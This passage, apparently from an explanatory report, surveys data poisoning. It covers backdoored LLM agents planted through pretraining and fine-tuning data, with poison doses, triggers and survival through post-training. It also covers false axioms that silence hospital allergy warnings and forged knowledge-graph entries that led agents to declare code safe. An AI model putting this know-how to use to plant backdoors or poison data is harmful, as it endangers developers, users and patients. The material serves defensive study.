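Hu and colleagues prefer the 32-try measure because an attacker whose trigger reaches many users needs only one success. The lower figure applies to a single user making a single request. The runs also varied widely. With the ordinary path, the three 1.7-billion-parameter agents scored between 24.4% and 83.5%, so the rise with model size is more reliable than the figures in the middle row.

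Several controls tie the behaviour to the poison. Models given the same training without poison never produced the command. After post-training, the poisoned models never produced it in response to 300 ordinary terminal requests, and did so in at most 0.06% of samples when the rare string was left out of the test prompts. The poisoned and clean models were similarly capable, with the 4-billion-parameter models averaging 58.5% with poison and 58.3% without on standard benchmarks after pretraining.

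The ordinary path's 92.7% is good evidence that a planted command can survive post-training, but some of the gap between it and the rare string's 10.5% may come from the test tasks rather than the trigger. The test prompts for the ordinary path were requests to set up software, and at least some of them asked the agent to use a remote setup script, which is already close to the planted behaviour. For the rare string, Hu and colleagues deliberately removed requests to download or install anything. They describe no control in which a setup request names another company's path.

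Post-training made the backdoor activate more often. Before it, the 4-billion-parameter models responded to the ordinary path on 30.2% of prompts on average, with individual runs ranging from 1.3% to 85.0%. After fine-tuning taught them the format of a conversation, the average rose to 92.0% and changed little in the two later stages. A developer who checked only the pretrained model could easily have missed the backdoor.

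Lower doses had much less effect. Hu and colleagues tested them with the rare string at 4 billion parameters, in one run each. With 50,000 poisoned documents, or 0.01% of the tokens, the finished agent produced the command on 0.8% of prompts in 32 tries. With 2,500 documents (0.0005%), it did so on 1.4%. Less poison is unlikely to have worked better, and Hu and colleagues attributed the reversal to noise. On the same tasks without the trigger, the rate was zero.

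They tested no defence other than the clean post-training itself. They recommend preferring trusted sources of text and, since nobody can guarantee clean data, checking the agent's commands before they run. A developer could isolate the agent from the rest of the machine, permit only listed commands or ask a person to approve risky ones. These measures apply whatever the trigger is.

### Why a stated rule outlasted an imitated dialogue

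Hu and colleagues wrote two kinds of poisoned documents. Some were invented conversations in which a user's message contained the trigger and the assistant answered with the command. The others were prose, such as a manual page or a note on a software change, that presented the link between trigger and command as a fact. The results in the table come from the prose documents. With the conversations, the 4-billion-parameter agent reached only 3.2% for the ordinary path and 0.0% for the rare string.

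Hu and colleagues suggest that the imitated conversations are weakened by their resemblance to what the agent will later do, although one would expect it to help. The conversations teach the model a way of replying, and clean post-training then supplies more than 100,000 examples of other, harmless replies in similar situations. The attacker also has to guess how the developer will mark the turns of a conversation. The imitated conversations used 32 public formats, but the finished agent used a different one.

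A model learns a rule stated in prose as it learns other facts from web text, and can later apply it in formats and situations that no poisoned document showed. Post-training teaches the model to use a terminal but contains nothing that contradicts the rule, so it does not remove the association.

Hu and colleagues offer this explanation after the fact, as a possibility, and did not examine the models' internal workings. The prose also came in more styles than the conversations did (50 against 20), which may have helped the rule to generalise. Whatever the cause, a filter that searches web text for suspicious chat transcripts would remove the weaker poison but miss the prose, which is more effective.

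### Agents poisoned during fine-tuning

An attacker who reaches the fine-tuning data needs far fewer records. *Malice in Agentland* varied the number of poisoned examples meant to make an agent send a customer's or user's details to an outside server. For an agent that used retail tools and had about 4,000 training examples, 40 poisoned examples had no effect, 80 produced the action on 1.02% of tasks, and 100 (2.5% of the dataset) produced it on 97.13%. Because the threshold is so sharp, a defender who removed a modest share of the poisoned examples might stop the attack completely or might change nothing.

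For a web-browsing agent trained on about 45,000 examples, 225 poisoned ones (0.5%) were the fewest that had any effect, and 454 gave an attack success rate of 99.1%.

The poisoned-environment attack, in which the attacker controls only a page or tool that a teacher model visits, was about as effective. The trained agents performed the harmful action on 100% of retail tasks and 91.65% of web tasks. The trigger in this experiment was the attacker's injected instruction, so ordinary prompt injection could explain part of the result. Before the training, the same instruction had worked on 17% of retail tasks and 41% of web tasks, and the poisoned data accounts for the increase.

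Clean training did little to remove these backdoors. After backdoored models were fine-tuned on as many as 5,000 clean tool-use examples, the attack's success rate stayed above 90%. For the web agent, it stayed at 100%. However, these models had been trained on heavily poisoned data (50% of examples for tool use and 25% for the web), so a lightly poisoned model might recover more easily. Three rounds of reinforcement learning on 200 clean retail tasks lowered the success rate only from 99.7% to 99.6%. The training rewarded the agent for completing the customer's task, which a poisoned agent can do while also leaking data, so nothing discouraged the leak.

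An attacker who publishes a model can use as much poisoned data as they want. In *Kerkoporta*, Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) studied an attacker who controls all the fine-tuning of a coding agent and then releases the model. Such an attacker has to keep the model good enough that people will want it, and fine-tuning on poisoned examples made it worse at programming. A short round of reinforcement learning repaired the damage and left the backdoor in place. The attack reached success rates of up to 96.2%, and some of the poisoned models beat the clean originals on standard benchmarks. The backdoor practically disappeared when the poisoned examples did not include written reasoning that acknowledged the trigger. A developer who logs an agent's reasoning might therefore be able to detect the attack by finding that acknowledgement. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026), security researchers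 at Microsoft, also warn in *Trained to betray* that poisoned datasets and poisoned copies of models can lead coding agents to run malicious code.

### What stays constant

Souly and colleagues tested simple behaviours: producing gibberish, switching languages and complying with harmful requests. Their largest pretrained model had 13 billion parameters, compared with 520 billion in the example NIST cites. They leave open whether more complicated behaviours need more poisoned data.

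The results of Hu and colleagues suggest that they do. In five runs, which together covered all three model sizes and both triggers, 250 poisoned documents never produced the planted command. At roughly 200 tokens each, these documents came to only about 50,000 tokens, compared with 420,000 in the gibberish experiments. But length can't be the whole explanation, because 2,500 documents contain about 500,000 tokens, and at that dose no finished agent produced the command on more than 1.7% of prompts, wherever in the prompt the trigger appeared. The planted command is a more specific behaviour than gibberish, and it had to persist through three stages of post-training that the gibberish experiments did not include.

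Hu and colleagues also trained models of each size on 50,000 documents containing the rare string, with more clean text for larger models. The success rates were 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8%, in order of model size. They should have been similar if only the number of poisoned documents mattered, and should have fallen steadily with model size if only the percentage mattered. These results support neither rule, because each figure comes from a single run and results varied widely between runs elsewhere in the study.

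Model size also affects how well an attack works. In *Malice in Agentland*, 200 poisoned examples gave a success rate of 47% in a model with 3 billion parameters and nearly 100% in models with 7, 14 and 32 billion. Hu and colleagues likewise found larger models more vulnerable. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, however, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) found that larger models kept less of the effect after fine-tuning. They poisoned pretraining data to make models favour one company over a rival, then fine-tuned the models on clean conversations. A model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the effect, and one with 709 million kept less than 15%. Their poison had no trigger, and clean training has more chances to weaken a general preference, which comes up in all sorts of text, than a reaction to one rare phrase. Their models were also mostly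 smaller than those of Hu and colleagues, and nobody has run both attacks on the same models.

The choice of trigger can matter as much as the amount of poisoned data. In *Malice in Agentland*, with 5% of the web agent's examples poisoned, a trigger that read like normal page text worked 98.2% of the time, while a string of random-looking codes of the same length worked 8.4% of the time.

It is well supported that, for a given behaviour, trigger and training method, adding clean data hardly raises the number of poisoned records an attacker needs. On this evidence, 250 is not a general threshold, but expressing the number needed as a percentage of the training set is still misleading. A developer who doubles the training set has no reason to expect to be any safer, and will probably have collected the extra text from more people they don't know.

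### Would 250 documents reach the training set?

Most of these experiments put the poison directly into the training data. On the real web, a crawler has to collect it first, and developers then discard most of what crawlers collect. Graf and colleagues estimated the losses for an attacker who posts comments on other people's web pages. They multiplied three probabilities: that a page has comments, that a comment remains when a program extracts the page's text, and that the page then passes the developer's filters. For pages from a large public crawl in 2025, they obtained

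0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%.

Filters caused most of the loss of poisoned pages after the comment was in place. Rules on features such as length and repetition kept 28.8% of the pages, language checks kept 40.4% of the remainder, and a quality classifier kept 47.1% of what was left. Removing duplicate documents made no difference, presumably because each comment was on a different page. Graf and colleagues did not test filters that look for repeated passages within pages, which might catch an attacker who posts the same comment everywhere.

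To get 250 poisoned pages into the training set at this rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages. Only 3.4% of those would have comments, so an attacker who could identify them in advance would need to post on roughly 6,300. Software could automate this. These estimates are probably too low, because Graf and colleagues avoided harming real sites by inserting their comments into stored copies of pages, where no moderator or spam filter could delete them.

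Their comments also averaged only 37.5 words, or perhaps 50 tokens, so 250 of them contain about 3% as many poisoned tokens as the 250 documents used by Souly and colleagues. The gibberish that worked reliably in the laboratory is the kind of poison least likely to reach the model, because some developers have a language model rewrite web text before they train on it. Graf and colleagues found that this step removed gibberish but preserved about two-thirds of false claims in readable prose. They did not test rules like those of Hu and colleagues, but these are also readable prose and might well survive.

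The losses apply only to text that passes through such a pipeline. The invented hospital trains on everything it copies from the volunteers' site. If an attacker had added 90 false answers, all 90 would reach the model unless another volunteer corrected them before the engineer made the copy.

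## What can one false axiom do, and how can an importer limit it?

An attacker needs dozens of false answers to plant a backdoor through the hospital's fine-tuning data, but may only have to change one line of an ontology to suppress an allergy warning. That line may be in a file nobody at the hospital has heard of, because ontologies import one another.

### How one import statement loads several files

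Many published ontologies use OWL, the Web Ontology Language, in which an ontology's name is a web address and each release can also have its own address. A builder imports an ontology by writing one of these addresses in an import statement. The loading program fetches that file and every file it imports, directly or indirectly, then passes all their axioms to the reasoner as a single set.

The hospital's own file lists only the drug ontology as an import, but if the chemical ontology imports a third one next month, the hospital will load that too without any change to its own file. OWL also lets a file contain axioms on any subject, so the chemical ontology could include one about allergies or patients.

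An import statement that gives an ontology's general address, instead of the address of a particular release, loads whatever file is there when it runs. Two hospitals with identical settings can therefore hold different axioms if one loads the ontology before an update and the other after it. Some groups publish through a redirection service, which forwards a permanent address to the file's current location. Anyone who controls the redirect can replace the file for every direct and indirect importer, as can the buyer of a lapsed domain.

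The attacker may be able to remove axioms without forging anything. Some loading programs can be set to skip an import they cannot find. If the import's address then returns nothing, the system keeps running without that whole file of axioms.

### The penicillin warning in six statements

OWL builds on description logics, a family of formal languages for classes and relations. In that notation, the warning for patient 12 follows from six statements:

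1. Amoxicillin ⊑ Penicillin
2. ∃contains.Penicillin ⊓ ∃isFor.PenicillinAllergic ⊑ NeedsWarning
3. contains(prescription7, dose7)
4. Amoxicillin(dose7)
5. isFor(prescription7, patient12)
6. PenicillinAllergic(patient12)

The symbol ⊑ means "is a kind of", ⊓ means "and", and ∃contains.Penicillin stands for everything that contains some penicillin. Only the first line comes from outside the hospital. The second line is the hospital's own rule that whatever contains a penicillin and is for a penicillin-allergic patient needs a warning. The last four lines are facts from the hospital's records.

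From the imported axiom and the fact that dose 7 is amoxicillin, the reasoner infers that dose 7 is a penicillin. Prescription 7 contains that dose and is for an allergic patient, so the rule applies and the reasoner derives NeedsWarning(prescription7).

Now suppose an attacker deletes the imported axiom. The five remaining statements don't contradict one another, so the reasoner reports no error. OWL treats a missing statement as unknown, not false, so the reasoner doesn't conclude that amoxicillin is safe, or even that it isn't a penicillin. But the hospital's software shows a warning only when the reasoner derives one, so here it shows none, which amounts to an all-clear.

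Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston accidentally lost a warning in much the same way. The alert reminded doctors to test the thyroid of patients taking amiodarone, a heart drug that can damage it. According to Fierce Healthcare's *CDS malfunctions widespread, often undetected*, the alert stopped working when someone changed the drug's internal identifier in another system. The rule still used the old identifier, so it no longer matched any patient. ThinkReliability, which publishes cause-and-effect analyses of failures, dates the change to November 2009 and the discovery to February 2013. Researchers noticed the fault by chance during a demonstration.

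An attacker can also add a false subclass, such as Azithromycin ⊑ Penicillin. Azithromycin belongs to a different family of antibiotics, and doctors often choose it for patients who cannot take penicillin. With this axiom, the assistant warns against it for those patients. A broader axiom, Antibiotic ⊑ Penicillin, would trigger the warning for every antibiotic. False warnings are at least visible, so a pharmacist may question them. But clinicians in Birmingham already overrode nearly all their allergy alerts, and many more false alerts would give doctors more reason to ignore the true ones.

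A contradiction does the most damage in theory. Suppose the attacker leaves the amoxicillin axiom in place and adds

Amoxicillin ⊓ Penicillin ⊑ ⊥,

where ⊥ is the empty class, so that nothing can be both amoxicillin and a penicillin. Together the two axioms imply that amoxicillin does not exist. That is odd but not yet contradictory, and if the university group tests its ontology by itself, the test will pass. At the hospital, however, the records contain dose 7, which is amoxicillin. No possible state of the world fits all the statements any more.

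Once the axioms contradict each other, every statement can be derived from them in classical logic. A conclusion follows if it is true in every situation that makes the axioms true, and when no such situation exists, any conclusion meets that condition. It follows that prescription 7 and every other prescription need a warning, and also that patient 12 is a kind of penicillin. In practice, most reasoners detect the contradiction and refuse to answer. If the hospital's software then treats the failed query as one that returned no warnings, a single added axiom disables every allergy check in the hospital.

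### Why adding axioms cannot remove a warning

Description logics of this kind are monotonic, which means that new axioms never cancel old conclusions. Peñaloza (2020), in *Axiom Pinpointing*, states the property for any set of axioms O, any larger set O′ that includes it, and any conclusion c. With ⊨ for "entails",

if O ⊨ c and O ⊆ O′, then O′ ⊨ c.

This holds because O is part of O′, so every situation that makes all of O′ true also makes all of O true, and c is true in every such situation.

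An attacker who can only add axioms therefore cannot stop the reasoner from deriving the warning for patient 12, even by adding false axioms about amoxicillin. To suppress the warning, an attacker has to delete an axiom it depends on (editing one counts as deleting the old version), exploit a rule that has an exception, or cause a contradiction and hope that the software fails silently.

A hospital could therefore load additions automatically once they pass a test for contradictions, and hold every deletion or edit until a pharmacist has reviewed it. If none of the hospital's rules has an exception, no warning can disappear between reviews. However, mistaken axioms would stay in use longer and keep causing false warnings.

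### Exception rules

Many clinical rules have exceptions, which break monotonicity. A rule of the form "warn unless X" gives fewer warnings as the system learns of more cases where X holds.

*Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes nine faults in hospital alerts, several of which work like this. One organisation had an alert that suggested treatment to smokers who were not already taking a drug to help them quit. Its list of such drugs included the ingredient varenicline, which was then available only as a tablet for quitting smoking. In 2021 US regulators approved a varenicline nasal spray for dry eyes. When the spray entered the drug database, the software automatically added it to the list, and the alert stopped firing for smokers who used the spray but took nothing to help them quit. The fault was discovered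 because one of the researchers happened to see a Facebook advertisement for the spray.

At several organisations, alerts suggested beta-blockers for certain heart patients who were not taking one. The drug lists behind these alerts did not distinguish beta-blocker tablets from timolol eye drops, which contain a beta-blocker but treat glaucoma, so patients who used the drops got no alert.

These were accidents, and the additions were true, since the spray does contain varenicline. An attacker could make a false addition with the same effect. Suppose the hospital warned penicillin-allergic patients about every drug chemically related to penicillin, unless the drug ontology listed it as safe for them. The exception makes sense because many of these patients tolerate some related drugs. But an attacker could then remove the warning for amoxicillin by adding the single axiom Amoxicillin ⊑ SafeInPenicillinAllergy,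 without deleting anything.

When a rule has exceptions, deleting information can also add conclusions. In one of the faults at Brigham and Women's, a malfunction in an outside drug classification system caused an alert to recommend aspirin and similar drugs to patients already taking one. Presumably the alert no longer recognised the drugs that should have suppressed it.

All three faults that Wright and colleagues traced through users' complaints made alerts fire when they should not have. Patient Safety Solutions' *Patient Safety Tip of the Week* reports the same pattern from the Boston research, where alerts that had stopped firing were far more likely to go unnoticed than sudden bursts of extra ones. A hospital that relies on complaints will therefore tend to miss attacks that stop alerts from firing, which are the ones that matter most to its patients.

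Wright and colleagues recommend searching for lists that contain both a form of a drug that acts on the whole body and one that acts only locally, because such lists are often wrong. They also suggest an automatic notice whenever a new form of an existing drug enters the database. To defend against an attacker, a hospital could extend these checks by finding every class that appears after an "unless" in its rules and requiring a person to approve each new member. These classes are usually a small fraction of those in the ontology.

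### Pinned versions and consistency tests

Pinning means fixing the exact release that a system loads. The hospital can import a specific release by its address, but the owner of that address could still replace the file, so it is safer to keep a copy and record its hash. The hospital has to pin every ontology in the import chain. If it pins the drug ontology but its loader still fetches the chemical ontology from the web, anyone who controls the chemists' address could still inject false axioms. A signature would add evidence of who released the file, but not that its axioms are true.

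Pinning the ontology to one version prevents unexpected changes, but the hospital will eventually want new releases. Wright and colleagues note that drug databases often gain new medications daily or weekly, and an assistant using last year's ontology would give no class-based warnings for drugs added since. Pinning is mainly useful because it gives the hospital time to test each release before loading it.

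The obvious test is a consistency check, which determines whether all the statements can be true together. It detects the contradiction about amoxicillin, provided that the hospital runs it on the new ontology combined with its own records. The hospital can also use the reasoner to list any named classes that must be empty. This detects the problem earlier, because the class Amoxicillin must be empty even before anyone records a dose.

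Consistency tests can never catch a deletion from a consistent ontology, because any situation that makes all its axioms true also makes the remaining ones true. They also miss most false subclass axioms. Azithromycin ⊑ Penicillin causes no conflict unless another axiom rules it out, such as one that prevents anything from belonging to both antibiotic families. Ontology groups can add such axioms to make errors visible, but an attacker who replaces the whole file can leave them out, so the hospital would do better to keep a few in its own file.

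### What shape validation misses

Consistency tests don't detect missing information, but shape validation can. SHACL, the Shapes Constraint Language, is the web standard for this. A shape has a target, which selects entries in a graph, and a constraint that those entries must satisfy. For example, a shape might target every drug and require each to have at least one drug class. If the attacker deletes amoxicillin's only class, the validator reports a violation.

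If the attacker instead moves amoxicillin to the wrong class, the drug still has a class, so the data passes the shape. The hospital could write a stricter shape that requires amoxicillin to be in the class Penicillin. But that shape would state the same fact the hospital was importing, so the hospital might as well load the fact as its own axiom.

A shape can also miss an error because it doesn't apply to the affected entry. *A Review of SHACL* (Pareti and Konstantinidis, 2021) lists four ways to choose which entries a shape checks: by name, by class, as subjects of a given relation, or as objects of one. A shape that targets the class Drug ignores any entry without that label. If an attacker deletes the label from amoxicillin along with the class, the shape no longer checks amoxicillin, and the validator reports no violation.

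Naming the entry in the shapes avoids this, because the validator checks a named entry whether or not it is still in the graph. The definitions in *SHACL Validation under Graph Updates (Extended Paper)* (2025) assume that every named entry occurs in the graph, so results that rely on them do not cover an attacker who deletes the entry altogether.

Tesseract Academy's *Semantic-Integrity Defects Evade Static Analysis and Shape Validation* describes a real case in which a component of a popular open-source library generated shapes for names that did not occur in the data. The shapes matched no entries, so a standard validator returned "Conforms: True" although a required field was missing. Tesseract Academy built the tool that did best in its own comparison of four defects, so the overall score is weak evidence, but the validator's result follows from how SHACL defines validity. A hospital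 can catch this problem by counting how many entries each shape matched and treating zero as a failure.

Extra statements can also pass validation. Pareti and Konstantinidis show that a valid graph stays valid when someone adds statements with a relation the shapes never mention, unless a shape is "closed", which limits the relations an entry may have. An axiom making amoxicillin and penicillin mutually exclusive could therefore pass if no shape refers to that kind of statement. Even a closed shape restricts only statements whose subject is the targeted entry. If the hospital applied a closed shape only to amoxicillin, an attacker could attach the same axiom to penicillin, since mutual exclusion means the same in either order.

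By default, SHACL validation also checks the graph as written, without the conclusions a reasoner would add. So a drug's entries may all pass validation while a false axiom about a broader class changes what the reasoner concludes about that drug.

Tesseract Academy found one more defect that no tool caught, including its own. A program had reversed the direction of a relation. The equivalent in the hospital's ontology would be Penicillin ⊑ Amoxicillin instead of Amoxicillin ⊑ Penicillin. The reversed axiom is wrong, but it is properly formed and consistent with everything else in the ontology.

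### Which axioms a conclusion depends on

A justification for a conclusion is a minimal set of axioms that entails it, meaning that if any axiom is removed, the rest no longer entail the conclusion. The six statements behind the warning for patient 12 are a justification.

Peñaloza gives a simple way to find a justification with an unmodified reasoner. The method starts with the whole ontology and removes one axiom at a time, restoring it only if the conclusion no longer follows. The axioms left at the end form a justification, and finding it takes one query per axiom in the ontology. The explanation feature in Protégé, an ontology editor, also treats the reasoner as a black box.

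Finding all the justifications can be far harder, because a conclusion may follow by many routes. If amoxicillin connects to penicillin through a chain of 20 links, and each link can be made in two ways, there are 2²⁰ justifications, or about a million. *Union and Intersection of all Justifications* (2021) notes that finding them all is not feasible in general even for EL, a deliberately simple description logic that can express the hospital's six statements.

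The hospital can more easily find each axiom whose deletion alone would remove this warning. These are the axioms that belong to every justification. To find them, the hospital deletes one axiom at a time, checks whether the warning still follows, and restores the axiom before trying the next. This again takes one query per axiom, without listing the justifications. *Union and Intersection of all Justifications* gives faster algorithms for computing the set of these axioms and uses the result to repair ontologies.

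The hospital can remove the weak point by adding its own copy of Amoxicillin ⊑ Penicillin to its local file. The warning then has a second justification that contains only local axioms, so deleting the university's axiom would not remove the warning. By monotonicity, adding axioms would not remove it either, unless they used an exception or caused a contradiction. Copying the whole ontology would defeat the purpose of importing it, but the hospital could copy the axioms for the drugs and allergies most likely to kill someone.

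The hospital can divide its axioms into two groups to see how much a warning depends on other people's statements. *Semiring Provenance for Lightweight Description Logics* (2023) describes a common variant in which some axioms are "static", meaning always assumed to hold, and only the "refutable" ones appear in justifications. If the hospital makes its own statements static and the imported ones refutable, the justification for patient 12's warning shrinks from six statements to one. Many patients will have the same warning for the same reason, and *Planning with OWL-DL Ontologies (Extended Version)* (2024) exploits this kind of repetition by reusing the answer when two queries differ only in the names of individuals.

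Justifications also locate contradictions. In the hospital's case, the smallest contradictory set contains the true axiom that amoxicillin is a penicillin, the attacker's axiom that nothing is both amoxicillin and a penicillin, and the record of dose 7. The reasoner cannot determine which of the three is false. Someone in a hurry to restore the system might delete the true axiom, so an attacker who can only add axioms might still cause one to be deleted. Deleting the true axiom would clear the contradiction but also remove the warning.

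A conclusion that no longer follows has no justification to inspect, so once the warning is gone, the hospital can find out why it used to follow only if it has kept the previous release.

### Comparing class relations before and after an update

Once the hospital has both releases, it can compare what they imply. The reasoner computes every relation of the form A ⊑ B between named classes, first from the old ontology plus the hospital's own axioms, then from the new ontology plus the same axioms. Comparing the two results gives a list of relations lost and a list of relations gained.

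If the attacker deletes the amoxicillin axiom, Amoxicillin ⊑ Penicillin appears among the losses, unless other axioms still imply it, in which case the warning still works. The false azithromycin axiom appears among the gains. If the attacker reverses a relation, the original direction appears among the losses and the reversed one among the gains. No check on the new file alone would find the reversal.

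Comparing the text of the two files would be simpler but less informative. Editors often rearrange a file or replace one axiom with two that imply it, which changes the text but has no effect. However, one altered line high in the hierarchy can change the classes of hundreds of drugs, and a text comparison would show only that line.

A large ontology may gain and lose many relations each month for good reasons, and an attacker could wait for a big release to hide a malicious change among them. The hospital can shorten the lists by keeping only changes to classes that its rules mention, and review lost relations first. For the assistant's penicillin rule, a useful report would list the drugs that have entered or left the class Penicillin since last month, which a pharmacist can check in minutes.

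The comparison detects only changes in the results it computes, so it would miss a change to a dose limit or to a relation such as "reacts with" unless the hospital added those to the list of queries. The first import has no earlier release to compare with, and if the earlier release was already poisoned, the comparison shows no change.

### Restricting a module to its own terms

All these checks look for particular kinds of damage. A more ambitious approach limits what an imported file, or module, can affect at all. For example, the hospital might reject any axiom in the chemical ontology that mentions patients, allergies or prescriptions. A short program can enforce this rule, which blocks many attacks, such as an axiom that marks a whole group of patients as free of allergies.

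Banning certain words from an imported axiom does not fully limit its effects, though. The axiom ⊤ ⊑ Penicillin, where ⊤ is the class of everything, contains no term for patients or prescriptions, yet it classifies every dose in the hospital as a penicillin and triggers a warning on each one given to an allergic patient.

Logicians have a stricter standard for a module that leaves the importer's own subject alone. Let O be the hospital's own statements and M the module. Adding M is a conservative extension of O if it yields no new conclusions in the hospital's own vocabulary: for every statement c that uses only terms from O,

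if O ∪ M ⊨ c, then O ⊨ c,

where O ∪ M is the two sets combined. The reverse always holds, by monotonicity.

Such a module would be very safe. It could not add a false warning. Deleting some of its axioms could not remove any conclusion in that vocabulary either, because the hospital's own statements already entail them all. And if the hospital's statements were consistent, the module could not make them contradictory, because a contradiction would entail new conclusions.

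But the drug ontology fails this test, as it must to be useful. The hospital's rule mentions penicillin and its records mention amoxicillin, so both terms are already in its vocabulary. The warning for patient 12 follows only if the ontology is imported, and the hospital imports it to get that new conclusion. A module fully passes the test only if it adds no new conclusions that can be stated in the importer's existing vocabulary.

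Deciding whether a module meets the standard is also at least as hard as ordinary reasoning. Suppose a module contains a single axiom c, written in the hospital's own terms. The module is a conservative extension exactly when O already entails c, so any method for deciding conservativity can also decide whether O entails c. Peñaloza reports that deciding entailment in description logics takes between polynomial and doubly exponential time in the size of the ontology, depending on the logic. The definition also covers infinitely many statements, since classes can nest inside one another without limit. Comparing named classes can prove that a module is not conservative if it reveals a new relation, but finding no new relation does not prove that the module is conservative.

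A partial version is still useful. The hospital could allow the drug ontology to yield new relations between drugs and drug classes, but not new conclusions about which patients have allergies. It would test the second condition on its actual records by querying the reasoner for each patient's allergies with and without the import. This would not prove that the condition holds for all possible records, but it would cover the hospital's current patients.

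### How proof assistants list their axioms

Mathematicians who use a proof assistant have a similar problem, because they build on large libraries that other people wrote. In Lean, a widely used proof assistant, a small program called the kernel checks each step of a proof. Lean's main library, Mathlib, contains more than 250,000 theorems. Anyone can have Lean list the axioms a theorem depends on, directly or through other theorems.

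For an ordinary theorem, the list is short. *Mapping Uncharted Symmetries* (2026) explains that complete proofs normally depend on a few standard axioms. Two concern equality, and a third is a form of the axiom of choice. If an author has left a gap, the list includes sorryAx, an axiom that stands in for the missing proof.

A Lean file can compile without proving what it should. *AXLE* (Xin, Schneidman and colleagues, 2026) describes an online checking service that accepts a proof only if it has no gaps, uses no axioms beyond the three standard ones and proves exactly the statement in a separate reference file. To save time, the service doesn't check that every item in the loaded library went through Lean's kernel, so someone could defeat it by using Lean's programming features to insert an unchecked item. Stricter tools recheck each item. In a test on 1,000 real requests, the typical check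 took about 10 times as long with one of these tools and 99 times as long with another.

An axiom list also doesn't show whether the theorem means what its name suggests. *Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?* (2026), an audit of a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, therefore prints both the exact definition of the hypothesis and the axioms behind the proof. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) lists the axioms of every successfully compiled proof in its experiments, but states that this does not independently validate the mathematics.

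Assumptions can also enter without being axioms. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP* = RE* (2026) describes a project that stops its build whenever a theorem's axioms differ from an expected list. The team once turned an unproved premise into an explicit condition of the theorem ("if this holds, then…"), and such conditions don't appear in the axiom list. A later change relaxed the expected lists, and an audit caught it fourteen minutes later. A hospital that keeps a list of approved axioms would have to protect that list as carefully as the ontology.

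The hospital could not copy Lean's short whitelist because nearly every line of an ontology is an axiom, whereas Mathlib's theorems all follow from a handful. For a single warning, the counterpart of Lean's list is a justification, which is a minimal set of axioms that entails the warning.

The hospital can more easily copy how Lean handles deletions. If someone removes a theorem from a Lean library, every proof that uses it fails to compile, so whoever maintains those proofs finds out at once. Removing an axiom from an ontology causes no such failure, because nobody has written down which conclusions should follow from the ontology. The hospital can list those conclusions itself, starting with "amoxicillin is a penicillin", and refuse to load any release from which one of them no longer follows.

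## What happens when an AI agent queries a corrupted knowledge graph?

The invented hospital's assistant relies on a reasoner to draw conclusions, but many newer systems leave that step to a language model. An AI agent takes a question, queries a knowledge graph, reads the facts that come back and draws a conclusion from them. If one of those facts is false, even an agent that reasons well will reach a false conclusion, unless something about the fact makes the agent doubt it.

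*Oracle Poisoning* (Kereopa-Yorke, Diaz and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents become suspicious, using a production knowledge graph of about 42 million nodes that describes a large body of software. Its nodes represent things such as functions and packages, and its relations record facts such as which function calls which. Agents access the graph through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting AI agents to tools and data.

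### Planting a few false entries

The team designed six attack scenarios. Five created three to six nodes each, 19 in total, which the team later removed. The sixth only altered the properties of one existing node.

The most worrying scenario concerned SQL injection, in which someone types database commands into a form and the program runs them without checking them. Programmers prevent this with a sanitiser, a function that makes such input harmless. When the researchers first asked an agent about a request-handling function, the agent did not find that function in the graph and answered that it could not confirm any protection. The researchers then added three nodes, linked as a chain of calls: the request handler, a sanitiser that did not exist in the real software, and a database function. The agent followed the chain and concluded that the risk "appears to be mitigated".

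The agent was cautious because it had found no sanitiser, so supplying one was enough to remove that caution. A hospital that replaced its reasoner with an agent would lose the protection that monotonicity gives against an attacker who can only add facts.

In another scenario, the team added a fake package with the version number 99.0.1, and the agent recommended it as the latest release. The real package registry was untouched, so a check of the registry alone would have found nothing wrong.

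The attacker needs write access to the graph. In this deployment, the agents' tool used a shared database session that allowed writing, so any logged-in user could alter the graph. An outsider could trick a user into running a prepared query or compromise the ingestion pipeline, the programs that read source material and write it into the graph.

### How often the models accepted the false entries

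Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues ran each of two scenarios, the sanitiser and the fake package, 30 times on each of nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The false entries were competently made, with names that followed the software's conventions. One trial timed out, and the models accepted the false facts in the other 539.

In the main sanitiser trials, the tool returned the same poisoned result whatever the model asked for. The researchers repeated these trials with a live poisoned database and got consistent rates. The figures therefore measure how a model responds to a false result once it has one, and give little indication of how easily it would come across three false nodes among 42 million.

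The 100% rate also depends on counting ambiguous answers as acceptance. Six of Claude Sonnet 4.6's 30 answers about the sanitiser accepted the protection as real but added caveats. Counting these as acceptance is reasonable if a reader would act on the "yes". If they don't count as acceptance, that model's rate falls to 80%, while the other eight models stay at 100%.

The wording of the question mattered far more. The main trials asked for a yes or no answer on whether SQL injection was mitigated. When the researchers asked three models for an open-ended analysis of the function's security, acceptance fell to 3.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 6.9% for GPT-5-mini and 55.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues attribute the fall to hedging, which does not necessarily mean that the models detected the forgery. The direct question is the more relevant test for automated decisions, because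 software that approves or blocks something on an agent's advice usually needs a yes or a no.

Crude forgeries usually failed. Three models never accepted a sanitiser with a suspicious name, and they accepted one with a reasonable name but the wrong kind of file 15–32% of the time. They also rejected most fake entries that presented insecure code as an established pattern, accepting these in 0–20% of trials. Their training let them recognise the code as bad practice, whatever the graph contained. A model can reject a false fact this way only if its training covered the correct one. That training probably covered amoxicillin being a penicillin, but it cannot have covered what a particular hospital's software contains or how a drug approved last month is classified.

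Whether a model accepts a false fact can also depend on how the fact reaches it. GPT-5.1 never accepted the fake sanitiser when the researchers pasted the data into the question, but always did when the same data came from a tool. Models do not always accept data more readily from tools than from users, however. In a separate experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted the data in every trial when it came in a user's message, but in only 40% of trials with one of the tool formats. A test of an agent therefore has to deliver the data the same way the finished system will.

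The researchers did not test human analysts, who might also trust a plausible entry in their own company's database. The agents proved vulnerable, but it is unknown whether they are more vulnerable than the people they assist. The models tested now have successors, and Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues recommend repeating such tests after every model upgrade.

### ROAR and learned representations

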